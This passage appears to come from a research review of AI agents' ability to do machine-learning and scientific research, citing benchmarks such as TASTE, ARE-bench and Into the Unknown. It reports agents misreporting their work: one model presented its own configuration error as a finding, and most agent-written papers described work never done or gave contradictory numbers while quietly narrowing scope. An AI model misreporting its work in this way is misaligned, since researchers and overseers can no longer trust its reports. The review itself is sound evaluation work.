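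Newer models did no better in a November rerun. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports that two models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly under 50% could be bad luck, but one well under 40% would mean that the model consistently preferred the proposals experts liked less, perhaps because it rewarded ambition or polish where they looked for feasibility. Either way, the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement has improved along with the models' engineering.

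Poor judgement also limits training. With a judge that is right 60% of the time, a developer would need about seven times as many comparisons to detect the same difference in quality as with one that is right 77% of the time. This assumes the judge's errors are random. If the judge consistently favours a certain style, the agent will only learn that style from more comparisons.

### Automated researchers with a measurable goal

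Agents did far better at safety research when they could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, trying to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

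This result and *TASTE* concern the same broad subject, so the subject alone can't explain why agents succeeded at one and struggled at the other. In *TASTE*, a model has to predict which proposal is better before anyone has tried them, whereas an agent with a measurable goal can try an idea, see the score, and drop the idea if it fails.

Experiments that take little time and compute can make up for poor judgement. Suppose only one idea in 20 works and an agent can't tell in advance which ideas will work. If it tests 60 ideas, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. An expert who could pick a working idea half the time would need only two or three attempts, but both would probably succeed. The agent's approach fails when each test takes a month on a large cluster, or when the agent has no score to tell it which idea worked.

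The study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used small models, which suit the agents' approach because experiments on them take little compute. Someone also had to identify the ten failures and find ways to measure them before the agents started. That work is similar to evaluation design, at which METR found models only borderline.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

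The 65% is partial credit, not a success rate. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depended on judgement or on inferring a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

An AI can make an error of judgement in an experiment even when its engineering is competent. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran without trouble, and an automatic check for a complete results table would probably have passed the experiment.

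Fable 5.1 also failed at a graphic design task, which was unrelated to research. It was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered graphic, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

Models released since October have not reached the standard either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November and found that none met it, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As long as Epoch removes such tasks, models will tend to fall short on the remaining ones, even as agents take over more of the work.

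In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI models, which failed every task. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he judged that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked acceptable on the surface but had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather rewrite it from scratch. He estimated a 5% chance that a model would manage that task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

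### Requests in the middle of a project

Researchers usually work on projects that are already under way. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from recruited researchers' sessions with AI agents. Each task gives the agent a real request and the project's files as they were when the researcher made it, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. The agent also gets a summary of which earlier requests still apply, about ten on average. A checklist covers what the researcher asked for and what a competent colleague would have inferred.

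GPT-6.1 Sol passed every item on 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9%. The other five models scored below 40%. Passing every item is a much stricter standard than the one behind Epoch's 65%. The checklists average about 16 items, and a model that met each item independently 65% of the time would pass a 16-item checklist about once in a thousand attempts.

In one task, two attempts to repair a model's training both got it running again, with the error measure and the parameters changing as they should. Both would have passed a test of whether training resumed. One attempt passed all 20 items. The other passed 16, because it had altered the scientific method by changing how the code handled coordinates, labels and parts of the training objective that the original paper specified.

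Much of the difficulty came from the project's history. Three models each passed about 69% of the tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice. Their pass rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4% when the checklist also covered earlier decisions and the contents of the project's files. If the tasks were of equal length and the slope were 0.6, that drop would shorten a 50% horizon by a factor of four to seven. Adding items makes a perfect score harder, so some drop was inevitable. But the three models had been almost level before, and the added items separated them by up to 11.6 percentage points, so those items measure something the narrower check missed.

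Experimental design was among the three hardest stages for every model, as we would expect if agents lack research judgement. But so was execution, even though running experiments is much closer to engineering. Agents therefore struggle with real research partly because they have trouble keeping track of a project, which METR's self-contained tasks hardly test. This could also explain some of the low success rates inside OpenAI.

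### Judgement or machine learning?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Into the Unknown* that agents don't do well at open-ended research in other sciences either, which suggests that machine learning itself isn't the problem. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and set conditions for a good follow-up to meet. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and only a few problems were in scientific machine learning. About half the problems had no single measure to improve, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

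Each of nine agents wrote a paper on each problem, with no time limit, and could return to its work up to five times. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Before the science came into question, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

The agents knew the conditions in advance, so their failures can't be explained by not knowing what the scientists wanted. Lee and colleagues found that the agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom went back after a wrong turn, and reduced the scope of the problem without saying so. These are failures of judgement in a broad sense, but they also involve honesty and persistence. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have helped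 it, though its papers still failed the remaining conditions.

The results can be arranged by subject and by method of scoring:

| | A program measures success | Success needs an expert's judgement or criteria |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Agents' methods beat ideas from 28 researchers | Best model matches 60% of expert choices, against 77% for people |
| Other work | Mythos 5 solves software tasks that defeated earlier models | Models trail people at scoring arguments; none of 135 science papers meets its conditions |

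Agents do well in the left column and badly in the right, whatever the subject. This suggests that the gap comes from the need for judgement rather than from machine learning itself. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different models and standards, and some tasks in the right column are also longer and less self-contained. A better test would give agents the same machine-learning problem with and without a way to measure success. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to this when they withheld the scoring method on four *TasteVal* problems. Opus 5.0 did worse without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

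Agents can evidently improve quickly on work that only people can judge, even when they still fail at most of it. The Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, roughly double the 8.3% for Opus 4.8. From 2.5% to 15.8%, the odds of success rose about sevenfold, equivalent to 3.3 doublings of a task horizon with a slope of 0.6. Better scaffolds account for some of that gain, and freelance projects aren't research. The *TASTE* rerun found no such improvement in choosing between research proposals.
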